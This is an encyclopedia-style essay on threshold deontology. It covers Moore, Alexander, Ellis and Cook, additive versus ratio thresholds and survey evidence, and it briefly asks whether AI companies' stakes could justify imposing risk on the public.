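# Threshold deontology and endangering the public for profit or a mission

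## What is threshold deontology?

Threshold deontology is the position that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they do more good than harm, but become permissible once the alternative is bad enough. Even a fairly large gain does not justify them, but averting a catastrophe might. Philosophers also call the position moderate deontology, because it lies between the view that results alone decide what is right and the view that some acts are wrong whatever happens.

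Christa Johnson's *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (2019) begins with two cases that show why the middle position appeals to people. Leona is a surgeon with five patients who will each die without an organ transplant. A sixth patient, healthy and in for a routine check-up, is a perfect match for all five. In the other case, Janik has discovered that a series of nuclear devices is about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston. The only way to stop them is to remove a detonator that someone has put inside an innocent bystander, which would kill the bystander. Many people think that Leona may not kill the healthy patient but that Janik may kill the bystander.

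These two answers are awkward together, because Leona and Janik would be doing much the same thing, killing one innocent person without consent to save others. The cases differ in a few other ways (the bombs, unlike organ failure, are somebody's crime), but the number of lives seems to be the main reason the answers differ. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, legal philosophers who disagree about thresholds, give a cleaner example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), where only the number changes. On a threshold view, a person may not torture an innocent to save two others, but may do it to save a thousand, if the threshold lies between two and a thousand.

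### Constraints and consequences

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their results. The right act is the one with the best results, no matter who produces them or how. If Leona's case is exactly as Johnson describes it, with no further effects such as frightened patients staying away from hospitals, a consequentialist has to say that Leona may kill the sixth patient, and in fact must. Some consequentialists try to avoid this conclusion by judging general rules instead of single acts, since a rule that let surgeons kill healthy visitors would do terrible harm. Their critics ask why anyone who cares only about results should follow the rule when breaking it would plainly do more good.

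Deontologists think consequentialism leaves out constraints, which are moral prohibitions on kinds of act that hold even when the act would do more good than harm. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2011) gives lying, killing innocent people and torture as typical examples. Constraints apply to each person's own conduct. If a gunman credibly threatens to kill a dozen people unless a passer-by kills one, the passer-by must still refuse, even though more killings will take place. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler called this "extremely odd", at least on the surface, because if killing is so objectionable, it is unclear why the one killing that would prevent twelve should be forbidden.

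Some deontologists answer that morality is primarily about not doing wrong oneself, which strikes many critics as self-absorbed. Others appeal to the victim's right not to be used for other people's benefit without consent. That right would also explain why most people accept some acts that kill. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley is about to hit five workers, and a bystander can switch it onto a side track where it will hit one. Most people think the bystander may do so. The five would be just as safe if the side track were empty, so the bystander is not using the one worker to save them. Leona, however, needs the sixth patient's body, so she would be using that patient.

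Absolutism is the view that some constraints may never be broken, whatever the consequences. Nelson (2022), in *Absolutism, Utilitarianism and Agent-Relative Constraints*, uses the philosopher Nicholas Denyer's definition, on which certain descriptions make any act that fits them wrong, whatever other descriptions it also fits. Janik's act would fit both "killing an innocent bystander" and "saving millions of people", and for an absolutist about killing, the first description makes it wrong. Nelson points out that absolutism by itself does not specify which acts are always wrong. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally counted the intentional killing of an innocent person among them. Someone who agrees has to give Janik the same answer they would give Leona, which means letting the bombs go off.

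Threshold deontologists think moral constraints hold until the consequences of keeping them become bad enough. The threshold is the point at which that happens.

### Moral catastrophes

Deontologists add thresholds mainly because of what Robert Nozick, a philosopher best known for defending strong individual rights, called moral catastrophes. For example, a hidden nuclear device will kill ten people, or a thousand, or a million, unless someone tortures an innocent person. Many people conclude that deontology must be false if it has to forbid the torture no matter how many people would die. A threshold is meant to answer this charge of fanaticism while keeping the verdict about Leona.

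The other way out is to accept the catastrophe. Its motto is a Latin saying that Immanuel Kant endorsed in 1795, *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, usually translated as "do justice though the world perish". Kant's own discussion is milder than the saying suggests. In *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, Kant calls it true "but somewhat boastful", and takes the part about the world perishing to mean "all the rascals in the world". Kant reads it as a duty on people in power not to restrict or extend anyone's rights out of sympathy or dislike, and remarks that the world will hardly end for having fewer evil men in it. The passage does not consider a case where doing justice would lead to millions of innocent deaths. Still, Kant also insists that rulers hold people's rights sacred "however much sacrifice it may cost the ruling power", which is hard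 to reconcile with a threshold.

### Moore's statement of the view

The version of threshold deontology that later writers usually discuss comes from Moore's (1989) article *Torture and the Balance of Evils*. An Israeli commission had largely defended the methods that the country's General Security Service used to interrogate terrorist suspects, and Moore asked whether the commission was morally and legally right. Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in the article and reprinted it in 1997 as a chapter of his book *Placing Blame*.

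In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Alexander states Moore's position before attacking it. Moore holds that some acts are wrong despite a net balance of good consequences, but that if the balance becomes good enough, a person is "morally permitted, and perhaps required" to do them. For example, nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate, but the act becomes permissible or even mandatory when enough people are in danger.

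In Alexander's summary of Moore's view, the balance of consequences overrides a constraint "especially" when the act averts something horrible, as opposed to making people quite well off. Suppose a consequentialist judges two projects equally good, one that saves a town from burning and one that makes a very large number of comfortable people somewhat richer. Moore would count the rescue towards the threshold much more readily than the enrichment. But "especially" is weaker than "only", so his position leaves open that an enormous benefit might count for something.

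The threshold is supposed to be very high. Moore thought almost none, and perhaps none, of the decisions a real interrogator faces would reach it. In everyday life, a threshold deontologist who sets it this high behaves just like an absolutist. It is harder to say exactly where the threshold should be, and Alexander thinks any answer will be arbitrary.

Another objection is that a deontologist who accepts thresholds has really become a consequentialist. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a constraint with a threshold must rest on comparing how bad the consequences of keeping it are with how bad the consequences of breaking it are. Moore answered that the wrongness of an act is not one more bad consequence to be weighed. If murder were simply a bad outcome, a person who could prevent two murders by committing one should commit it. Moore disagrees, because the prohibition concerns what this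 person does, and stopping two murders by other people falls far short of what could override it. In a later essay, *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore argued that a single principle applies above and below the threshold. The more stringent obligation wins, and below the threshold that is the duty not to kill. This reply seems enough to distinguish threshold deontology from consequentialism, since they require different acts in every case short of catastrophe. But Moore still has to explain what makes one obligation more stringent than another.

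### Permitted or required?

Johnson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson that makes these disputes easier to state. Someone infringes a constraint by acting against it, permissibly or not, and violates it if the act is impermissible. Absolutists think that every infringement of an absolute constraint is also a violation. For a threshold deontologist, Leona would violate the constraint against killing, while Janik would only infringe it. With this wording, the constraint may still apply to Janik in some way, and Janik may still have something to answer for.

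Moore's "and perhaps required" leaves open whether Janik must kill the bystander once the threshold is met. If the killing is only permitted, Janik does nothing wrong by refusing. If it is required, refusing is wrong, and everyone between Washington and Boston has a complaint against Janik.

People sometimes describe the view as consequentialism taking over past the threshold. This suggests that Janik would be required to kill the bystander, not just permitted to, because a strict consequentialist recognises hardly any optional acts. But deontologists also believe in permissions to do less than the best, such as a parent's permission to save their own child instead of two strangers. Alexander and Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, find it equally plausible that these permissions have thresholds too and run out when using them would be disastrous enough. If so, there could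 be a middle range of cases in which Janik may either kill the bystander or decline. At higher stakes, Janik would no longer be free to decline, and it would be strange to still have that freedom when millions of lives were at stake.

### The absolutist reply

In 1958, Elizabeth Anscombe refused to argue with anyone who thinks it an open question, in advance, whether one might arrange the judicial execution of an innocent person. Such a person, she wrote, "shows a corrupt mind". Alexander and Moore dismiss this as impatience with the question, and it is weak as an argument. But it reflects a serious worry that someone who accepts a threshold for killing the innocent, however high, already thinks of innocent people as available to be killed if the threshold is met.

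Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, defends at greater length the absolutist view that some moral principles have no exceptions, mostly in writing about torture. He criticised the philosophers who were willing to condone torture after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A blog post on this work, Opinio Juris' *Is Torture Always Wrong?* (2011), lists several ways in which Waldron tries to make sense of an absolute rule. One is that torture taints whatever good comes out of it. Another is that the rule resembles a rule of a game, which players do not weigh against their wish to win. For example, a chess player who takes the king by moving a bishop like a knight has not won. The list also includes threshold deontology, as a way for a rule to be nearly absolute. In *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington* (2012), Mendus objects that Waldron's arguments either depend on religious conviction or support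 only a form of rule utilitarianism. The game comparison does look weak against Janik's case, because people can usually stop playing a game in an emergency.

Absolutists have a stronger argument when they discuss what happens to people and institutions that accept exceptions. In a review of Uwe Steinhoff's *On the Ethics of Torture*, Gregory Fried writes as an absolutist about torture, though he finds some of Steinhoff's cases hard to reject. In Germany in 1988, police beat a kidnapper until he revealed where he had hidden a child in a wooden box, and the child lived. Fried concedes that torture could be justified in a case like that, or to find a nuclear bomb in a city. But he thinks far-fetched examples are poor training for judgment. He points to the United States after 2001, where government lawyers justified torture for some terrorists and the practice then spread across several theatres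 of war. He advises anyone who breaks such a rule to seek pardon afterwards, never permission beforehand. This is a strong argument against announcing a threshold or building one into policy, but it does not show that Janik acts wrongly, which a strict absolutist has to show.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams offers a way to refuse the question altogether. He describes a person for whom some situations are "so monstrous" that it is insane to expect moral reasoning to give an answer in them. This person would also think it insane, or at least frivolous, to work out in advance what to do if one arose. A utilitarian, by contrast, will have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one. Williams's portrait of a decent person is convincing, but it is of little use to Janik, who has to do something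 in the next few minutes, or to anyone whose ordinary work might bring such a situation about.

### The question for AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do work of that kind. They owe duties to investors, who could lose money if a company holds back. They also have public missions, such as curing diseases or making sure that advanced AI arrives safely. Some of their own staff think the systems they are building could kill everyone. A company's position differs from Janik's because it would impose a risk rather than a certain death, and would impose it on the whole public rather than one bystander. It hopes partly to gain wealth, which Moore counted for less, and partly to prevent early deaths, which Moore counted for more. Could what these companies stand to lose or achieve ever be enough to justify that risk?

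## How does a threshold decide a case?

To decide whether the stakes are high enough, a threshold deontologist compares the harm an act does, H, with the harm it averts, B. In Johnson's version of Janik's case, a bomb will kill 10,001 people unless Janik kills the bystander, so H is one life, B is 10,001 lives, and the killing saves a net 10,000. A consequentialist checks only that B is larger than H, while a threshold deontologist also considers how much larger it is.

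Counting only lives makes the arithmetic simple, but most real decisions involve injuries, fear and lost money as well as deaths. Someone has to convert these harms into a common unit or decide that some of them do not count.

### Simple and sliding-scale thresholds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two main kinds of threshold. A simple threshold is a single level of bad consequences past which any constraint may be broken. If that level is 1,000 deaths, it would be wrong to lie to save 900 people but permissible to lie, torture or kill to save 1,100. Even if lying is too minor to be a constraint at all, cutting off one person's finger and killing fifty people would still become permissible at exactly the same point, which is hard to believe.

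A sliding-scale threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. In the Encyclopedia's example, it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Someone who uses such a threshold might lie to spare a stranger a broken leg, break a leg to save a few lives, and kill only to save thousands.

This is much closer to how people ordinarily think, but it leaves more to work out. A wrong can be more serious because it is a worse kind of act or because it has more victims. If killing one person is justified only when it saves at least 1,000 lives, how many lives must be saved to justify killing ten?

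### Adding or multiplying

An additive threshold is a fixed amount, T, by which the harm averted must exceed the harm done:

B − H > T

A multiplicative threshold is a fixed factor, m:

B > m × H

Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, call these the difference and the ratio versions of threshold deontology. To show how they differ, this section sets T at 1,000 lives and m at 1,000. The figure is only illustrative, and whether anyone could defend a particular number is a separate problem.

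| People killed | Additive rule: lives saved must exceed | Multiplicative rule: lives saved must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

For a single killing, the rules give nearly the same answer. They differ only if the killing would save exactly 1,001 people, which is enough under the multiplicative rule but one too few under the additive rule. For ten killings, the multiplicative rule requires saving about ten times as many lives as the additive rule does.

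The additive rule becomes very permissive as the numbers grow. It would allow killing a million people to save 1,002,000 others, because the difference of 2,000 meets the threshold. At that scale the rule is almost the same as consequentialism, so it gives people the least protection when someone proposes to kill a great many of them.

A threshold based on the difference between lives saved and lives lost also gives different answers depending on how one counts acts. Suppose the difference must be at least 1,000, and a commander can save 500 people in each of ten towns by killing one innocent person there. Each killing is forbidden if it counts as a separate act, because the difference is only 499. But if the commander treats all ten as a single operation, it kills ten people and saves 5,000, so the difference of 4,990 permits it, even though the outcome in every town is the same. The multiplicative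 rule, which requires saving 1,000 people for each person killed, forbids the killings under both descriptions, because 500 is less than 1,000 and 5,000 is less than 10,000.

Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, use a similar thought to argue that it is more rational to look at the ratio of lives saved to lives ended. Ending 100 lives to save 200 seems equivalent to making 100 trades of one life for two. If each trade is wrong, it is hard to see how making all of them together could be right. They offer this as a starting point for theorists, not a proof, but it is a strong argument against a purely additive rule.

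Multiplication has its own problem with wrongs that do no harm. If a lie hurts nobody, H is zero, and a thousand times zero is still zero, so the smallest benefit would justify it. The constraint against lying would then have no effect in the cases where it differs most clearly from a ban on causing harm. An additive rule with the same T for every constraint is too strict in these cases, since it would permit a harmless lie only to save more than 1,000 lives.

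One repair is to let H stand for the seriousness of the wrong, including the insult to the person deceived, although H is then no longer a count. Another is to combine the rules and require B to exceed T plus m times H, with a small T for lying and a large one for killing. The combined rule handles harmless lies better, but it brings back some of the additive rule's trouble with counting acts, and its defenders must justify two numbers, T and m, for each constraint.

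### What people's judgments follow

Experiments give some evidence about which rule people use. Participants read about Harry, who can save people from a terrorist attack only by a plan that kills innocent bystanders, and rated how confident they were that he should or should not go ahead. When the plan would kill 99 people to save 100, most were confident that he should not. They split about evenly over killing one to save two, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100. Killing 99 to save 100 and killing one to save two both save a net one life, so the net number of lives saved cannot explain why people judged them differently.

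A further experiment kept the ratio of people saved to people killed fixed and changed the difference between them. Participants considered killing one to save two, 10 to save 20, and 100 to save 200. Nelkin and colleagues report that the average answers were nearly identical. They then tried a more concrete story about shooting down a missile on its way to an inhabited house. People were more willing to act in this story, but the three averages were again nearly the same.

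This is good evidence that people do not use a purely additive rule, at least for numbers in the hundreds or below. It is weaker evidence that each person has a threshold. Average confidence could rise with the ratio because different people switch from no to yes at different ratios, or because everyone gradually becomes more confident without a definite switch. The results also give little support to a threshold as high as Moore's, since many participants accepted killing one person to save 100. Nelkin and colleagues accept that how people reason does not by itself settle which moral theory is correct.

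### Zamir and Medina's threshold functions

Nelkin and colleagues knew of no threshold theory that explicitly addressed the choice between ratio and difference. The legal scholars Zamir and Medina (2010), in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, had at least proposed writing thresholds as mathematical functions. They start from cost-benefit analysis, in which an economist adds up the gains and losses from a law and recommends it if the gains are larger. Because this method is consequentialist, it can lead the economist to recommend deceiving or harming some people whenever others gain more. Zamir and Medina keep the arithmetic but add that a law or act that infringes a constraint is permissible only if enough good is at stake. A threshold function determines how much is enough.

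Before applying the function, someone has to decide which benefits to count. Zamir and Medina discuss "excluders", which are rules for leaving some benefits out. For free speech, the candidates for exclusion include offence, harms that are small, unlikely or far in the future, and harms that result from a speaker rationally persuading someone.

Suppose a government wants to ban a pamphlet. The ban would prevent a few assaults next week, spare two million people some annoyance, and stop some readers from being convinced by a bad argument. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts all three benefits. If the excluders remove the annoyance and the persuasion, preventing the assaults has to be important enough to meet the threshold on its own. If the annoyances counted, two million of them might add up to enough to justify banning almost anything, so the choice of excluders can matter as much as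 the height of the threshold. Zamir and Medina also rank lives above any amount of money, which matters for companies with investors.

The threshold can depend on more than the size of the harm. When Zamir and Medina apply their method to terrorism, they also consider how culpable the aggressor is and how probable the attack is. Harming the person who planted a bomb plausibly requires less justification than harming the bystander in Janik's case.

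### Doubts about using a formula

Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that mathematical functions are the right way to think about the limits of constraints, partly because moral judgments are discontinuous. Someone might think that killing ten innocent people is justified only if it saves at least 10,000 lives, a ratio of 1,000 to one, but reject that ratio when killing ten million people is the only way to save the whole human race. Wonnell regards these as separate moral issues that no linear rule can settle.

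That is a good objection to a fixed ratio, but other functions can fit both judgments. If B must exceed 9,000 plus 100 times H, killing ten people must still save more than 10,000 lives, while killing ten million need only save about a billion. But the only reason to choose 9,000 and 100 is that they give the desired answers. A formula with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any set of judgments without explaining them.

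Wonnell's other reason concerns the experience of following a rule. A surgeon committed to not killing patients does not keep checking whether enough people need organs to justify killing one. Wonnell cites the legal scholar Charles Fried, who thought of catastrophes as extreme situations in which the normal categories of right and wrong do not apply. On this view, a catastrophe differs from lesser harms in kind as well as in size.

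A defender of formulas can reply that a formula describes which acts are permissible, and that good people need not have it in mind. Zamir and Medina cannot rely much on this reply, because they want their functions to guide legal analysis. But a legislator who calculates is much less alarming than a surgeon who does. Wonnell worries instead that public officials could abuse the method, because they have so much freedom to decide which acts are constrained and when the constraints yield.

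### The more stringent obligation

In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore holds that the more stringent obligation wins, both in ordinary cases and in catastrophes, so there is no separate threshold to add to the theory. This is his reply to the complaint that thresholds are alien to deontology and that deontologists add them only to escape counterexamples.

For Leona, the obligation not to kill the patient is more stringent than any obligation to save five people. As the number of people in danger rises, the obligation to save them becomes more stringent, and the threshold is just the point where it overtakes the obligation not to kill. This account fits a sliding scale well, since an obligation not to lie is weaker to begin with and is overtaken when fewer people are in danger. A simple threshold would require obligations of very different stringency to be overtaken at the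 same point, so the account fits it badly.

The account leaves open whether the rule is additive or multiplicative. If the obligation not to kill becomes ten times as stringent when there are ten victims, and the obligation to save people grows in the same way, the rule is multiplicative. If each extra victim adds only a little stringency to a large fixed amount, the rule is closer to additive.

Moore recognises that stringency needs a non-circular definition. If "more stringent" only means "the one that prevails", the principle is true but does not help with Janik. A useful definition would let someone measure the two obligations separately and then predict which prevails. Without one, Moore has explained how a threshold could belong naturally in a deontological theory, but not how to find the threshold.

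### After the threshold

It is not obvious how to reason once the threshold is met. Suppose 1,600 people are in danger and the threshold for killing one person is 1,000 lives. Killing one bystander would save 1,500 of them, and killing a second would save the other 100.

If consequentialism takes over, the second killing is permissible too, because 100 lives are more than one. But if each killing has to meet the threshold separately, only the first is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions both ordinary consequentialist reasoning and a method that gives extra weight to the agent's own acts, and leaves the matter open. The weighted method seems better here, because the second bystander should not lose the constraint's protection over an emergency that the first killing has mostly dealt with.

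### Sen's equivalence

Giving extra weight to one's own acts leads to a more serious problem. The Encyclopedia, which traces the problem to a 1982 article by Sen, suggests that a sliding-scale threshold may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that weights harms by who does them.

A consequentialist could arrive at the multiplicative rule by counting each death they cause as 1,000 deaths and every other death as one. If they kill H people, the weighted total is 1,000 times H, and if they refuse, B people die and the total is B. They should therefore kill exactly when B is greater than 1,000 times H, which is the multiplicative rule with m set to 1,000.

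This is an unusual kind of consequentialism, because people do not share one ranking of outcomes. In *Against Evaluator Relativity*, a reply to Sen, Regan says that a consequence-based morality gives each person something to maximise. The morality is evaluator neutral if that thing is the same for everyone, and evaluator relative if it is not. In Janik's ranking, a killing by Janik is as bad as 1,000 other deaths. In a stranger's ranking, Janik's killing counts as one death, and the stranger's own killings get the extra weight.

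Nelkin and colleagues point out that a neutral theory treating all killings as especially bad would always imply that killing one person to prevent two killings is better, since two killings are worse than one. It therefore cannot explain why people in their experiments cared about the ratio. Sen's kind of weighting avoids this objection because it makes killing someone oneself worse than a killing by someone else.

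If the equivalence holds, a threshold deontologist cannot point to a case that they get right and this kind of consequentialist gets wrong. The two would disagree only about reasons. The deontologist can still ask why one death should count as 1,000 in Janik's ranking and as one in everyone else's. The obvious answer is that Janik has a special duty not to kill, which is the constraint the weighting was supposed to replace.

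The match is also not exact. Suppose someone will kill two people next week unless they kill a different person today. All three killings would be their own, so the weighted totals are 1,000 for killing today and 2,000 for refusing, and the consequentialist recommends killing today. A threshold deontologist would normally forbid it, because saving two lives is far below the threshold. To restore the match, the consequentialist has to give extra weight only to what a person does now, which makes the ranking change over time as well as between people. The match also fails for threshold deontologists who think that Janik is permitted, but not required, to kill.

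Even a perfect match would not help anyone choose m. A consequentialist who counts Janik's killing as 1,000 deaths and a deontologist who sets the threshold at 1,000 lives both have to explain why the number is not 100 or 10,000.

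## Are thresholds arbitrary?

A threshold deontologist should be able to give some reason for whatever number they choose. Ellis (1992) argues in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* that they have no such reason.

In Ellis's example, terrorists have kidnapped someone and will kill their hostage unless a third person commits a murder for them. Ellis calls this murder Act 1, because it would save one person. Act 2 is murdering one person to save two, and the series goes up to Act 400, where the terrorists have hijacked a plane with 400 people on board. He supposes that a threshold deontologist thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is permissible, so on this view the murder must stop being wrong somewhere in between.

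Ellis asks how bad the consequences must be before they override a moral prohibition, and why the threshold lies there. Deontologists have explained at length why murder is wrong, and everyone has some idea of how bad it is when people die. But Ellis knew of no serious account of what makes the consequences bad enough, which he calls the sufficiency condition. Writers sympathetic to deontology tended to say they would need such an account without giving one.

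### Four claims that cannot all be true

Ellis sets out the problem as four claims:

- There is some number of lives at which the murder stops being wrong.
- Nobody can specify that number without being arbitrary.
- That number marks the line between right and wrong.
- The line between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Any three of these can be true together, but not all four. If the threshold is 57 lives, then murdering one person to save 56 is wrong but murdering one to save 57 is not, and nobody can explain why the threshold isn't a few lives higher or lower.

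Ellis considers it undeniable that the number, if there is one, divides right from wrong. That leaves three claims a deontologist could deny. Or they could accept the contradiction and carry on, perhaps citing Wittgenstein's remarks that contradictions do not matter until they have bad effects. Ellis replies that cases like his have actually occurred, and that a moral theory with nothing to offer in them is "in terminally poor shape".

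### Could there be a reason for the number?

Ellis is right that it is silly to deny that a threshold of ten deaths is arbitrary on the grounds that ten deaths are far worse than two. Eleven deaths are also worse than ten. The growing harm explains why there might be a threshold somewhere in the series, but it supports every number equally well.

A more sophisticated answer appeals to judgment, often citing Aristotle. On this view, no formula can settle the question, but a wise person who considers everything relevant will see when enough people are in danger. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric". A doctor can judge whether a patient is strong enough for an operation because the patient's age and heart affect the chance of survival, even if the doctor cannot explain exactly how. In the hijacking, however, the wise person already knows how many people will die under each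 option. If nothing about those facts favours 57 over 58, the wise person has no basis for choosing between them.

The threshold might have an exact location that nobody knows, but it is hard to imagine what could explain that location. If the threshold for murder were at Act 27, for example, what could anyone discover about 27 deaths that would explain why? Ellis compares this with the view that a foetus becomes a person at a precise but unknown moment. He thinks that view is false but sensible, because there might be more to learn about what a person is. One could even believe that God makes the foetus a person at a moment that looks arbitrary to everyone else.

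Ellis may be too quick here. Some philosophers think that every vague word has an exact but unknowable border, so that losing a single hair can make someone bald. Most people find this hard to believe, but its defenders have serious reasons for it, and they don't have to explain why the border of baldness is where it is. A deontologist could take the same view of thresholds. They would still have to explain what fixes a moral threshold, since the border of baldness is presumably fixed by how people use the word "bald". And a threshold that nobody could find wouldn't help someone decide whether to commit Act 27.

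### Weighing two kinds of reason

Ellis traces the arbitrariness to the two kinds of reason a threshold deontologist has to compare. Deontologists think murder is intrinsically wrong, meaning that its wrongness does not depend on its consequences. The reason to save the passengers is entirely about what will happen to them. Ellis thinks these reasons are incommensurable, so no single scale can measure both.

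If he is right, there are only two possibilities. One is that neither kind of reason outweighs the other, so a person facing Act 400 has a duty to commit the murder and a duty not to, and nothing can resolve the conflict. The other is that no amount of harm can outweigh the prohibition, so absolutism is correct. A threshold deontologist rejects both possibilities and so needs a common scale.

Ellis uses speed limits to show how a common scale would help. A driver who speeds along deserted roads to get someone with a heart attack to hospital has a good excuse, and one who speeds because he is late for dinner does not. People will disagree about cases in between, but they know what to argue about, because speed limits exist to reduce the risk of death and injury, and the first driver is also trying to save a life. People disagree about the hijacking in much the same way, but they have no common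 scale to appeal to.

This argument applies to far more than thresholds for murder. Suppose someone on the way to a promised lunch with a friend sees a stranger drowning in a canal. They ought to break the promise to help, though probably not if the stranger has only dropped a glove in the water. There is no unit for measuring promises against lives or gloves, and no exact point at which a stranger's trouble becomes serious enough to justify breaking a promise. Yet hardly anyone concludes that promises must either bind absolutely or lead to hopeless dilemmas.

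Ellis could answer that promising has a purpose, such as letting people rely on each other, and that this purpose guides the comparison. But a deontologist can reply that the ban on murder also has a purpose, perhaps to protect people from others who would use them. Ellis himself insists that every constraint needs some rationale. We cannot derive a numerical threshold from this one, but it helps explain why saving two people is not enough. People would have very little protection if anyone could kill them whenever doing so saved two others.

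Moore, Richard Arneson and Kevin Cole all wrote about Alexander's challenge in the same volume. Moore's principle in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* is that the more stringent obligation takes priority. This doesn't explain why an obligation to save 57 people should be more stringent than an obligation not to murder one.

### Baldness and colours

According to Ellis, the most popular response is probably to deny that the murder becomes right at any particular number. A man with no hair is bald, a man with a full head of hair is not, and no single hair makes the difference. Similarly, Act 1 could be clearly wrong and Act 400 clearly right, with unclear cases between them and no last wrong act.

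Other philosophers deny that there is such a number because they think the murder is always wrong. Some of them add that a person may still have to commit it, and others that refusing can be even more wrong. Ellis points out that these views face the same problem, because there would still have to be a point at which the person has to commit the murder, or at which refusing becomes the greater wrong.

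The comparison with baldness, which Ellis discusses at more length, seems to require degrees of wrongness. Ellis accepts that murder is a more serious wrong than theft and that seriousness can vary gradually, despite the possible objection that prohibitions do not have degrees, since the law prohibits theft just as much as murder. He also makes his series smooth by adding intermediate cases. Between murdering someone to save 56 people and murdering someone to save 57, one can imagine murdering someone to save 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel.

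Some deontologists have pictured a sudden change instead. Thomas Nagel suggested that killing an innocent person might become permissible if it were the only way to prevent something like fifty deaths. Nozick compared the change to the sudden jumps studied in catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics. But Ellis sees nothing in deontology that rules out a gradual change.

Ellis objects that the border's location is arbitrary however blurred the border is. Red shades into orange, so someone who needs an exact boundary has to choose one arbitrarily, but they cannot put it among the blues, because the range they choose from is not arbitrary. Ellis thinks that for murder the range is arbitrary too, because nobody can explain why the change should happen roughly between 50 and 60 lives rather than roughly between 7 and 20.

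This is Ellis's best argument. The comparison with baldness shows that a concept can be useful without a sharp border, so deontologists need not supply an exact number. But it does not show that anything makes the unclear cases fall where deontologists want them. With colours, where the unclear cases fall depends on people's agreement about which things are red and which are orange. Ellis denies that agreement could settle this in morality, because a person has to be able to conclude that their whole society is mistaken. If everyone agreed on a threshold of 50 and nobody could say why, he would find the agreement bizarre and would not treat it as evidence about when murder is permissible.

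### Asking people where the threshold is

Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, defends finding thresholds by asking people, the method that Ellis rules out. Cook accepts that the two kinds of reason are incommensurable and that no principle can weigh them.

Cook begins by replacing the exact threshold with a range. Moore had compared a threshold to the top of a dam, which water spills over when it rises high enough. Cook thinks this makes the change at the threshold mysteriously sudden. On his version, murdering one person might be wrong if it saves fewer than 50 people, optional if it saves between 50 and 100, and required if it saves more. A range has two edges, so Cook has to explain both. He puts the lower edge where people, on average, become unsure what to do, and the upper edge where they stop being unsure. The edges may differ from one culture to another, and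 he doubts that any culture is closer to the truth than the rest.

Alexander, whom Cook quotes, had already rejected this kind of evidence. Even if almost everyone's intuition favoured a threshold of 56, Alexander wrote in 2008, he would want "some deeper explanation" of why that intuition should settle the matter. Cook answers that moderate deontology is only meant to organise common-sense judgments, so its defenders can take those judgments for granted. But someone deciding whether to kill a bystander wants to know whether it would be wrong, and an accurate report of what other people think does not tell them.

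The method also depends on some questionable choices. Cook would exclude the answers of absolutists and strict consequentialists because they conflict with common sense, which removes much of the disagreement before anyone has measured it. The result also depends on which kind of average he uses. If three people put the threshold at ten, 100 and a million lives, the median is 100, but the mean is about 333,000.

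Ryazanov and colleagues' experiments on Harry's plan and on the missile give some idea of what such a survey would find. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and dropped anyone who failed an attention check. Each participant read about one plan and rated it from −5 (very confident that the person should not go ahead) to 5 (very confident that they should). The researchers also counted every rating above zero as a vote in favour.

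| Experiment | Killed | Saved | Average rating | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry, first experiment | 99 | 100 | −2.23 | 27% |
| Harry, first experiment | 1 | 2 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Harry, first experiment | 1 | 100 | 2.20 | 80% |
| Harry, second experiment | 1 | 2 | −0.16 | 49% |
| Harry, second experiment | 10 | 20 | 0.00 | 48% |
| Harry, second experiment | 100 | 200 | 0.27 | 59% |
| Missile | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 80% |
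| Missile | 10 | 20 | 2.30 | 80% |
| Missile | 100 | 200 | 1.85 | 77% |

The researchers analysed answers from 110, 135 and 129 people in the three experiments. (About a quarter of the 110 read a plan with only a small chance of killing anyone, which the table leaves out.)

The samples were small, and Ryazanov and colleagues designed the experiments to detect medium to large effects. They could therefore have missed a small effect of the net number saved, although it would have to be much smaller than the effect of the ratio. The difference between 27% and 48% is not statistically significant, but the corresponding difference in confidence is.

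The results are awkward for Cook, who thinks that a theory counts as deontological only if its thresholds are high, such as Nagel's fifty to one. About half of the participants would let Harry kill one person to save two. Each person judged only one plan, so the experiments cannot show where any individual would switch from no to yes. Still, a threshold based on a survey like this could easily be near two lives for one, and by his own standard Cook might then have to stop calling a theory with that threshold deontology. Nelkin and colleagues conclude, more naturally, that people may well have thresholds but set them much lower than philosophers assume.

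People's answers also depend heavily on the story. Support for killing one person to save two rose from 49% in Harry's case to 80% in the missile case. In another missile experiment, Nelkin and colleagues found that people generally favoured killing four to save five. They attribute the difference to the extra detail, since other studies have found that people are more willing to act in concrete cases.

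Another possible explanation is that Harry's plan works only if the bystander dies, whereas the people under the missile die as a side effect of the explosion. The defence would have worked just as well if the field had been empty. Many deontologists permit diverting the runaway trolley because the death it causes is also a side effect. The two stories may therefore involve different constraints, and if so, it would be a mistake to look for one threshold that explains both.

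In six studies with 719 participants in total, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that people's view of which of two acts was morally worse could reverse when the question took a different but equivalent form (*Moral preference reversals*). Psychologists had already found similar reversals in consumers' choices. If Cook averaged judgments like these, the threshold would depend partly on how he wrote the questionnaire.

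### One life short

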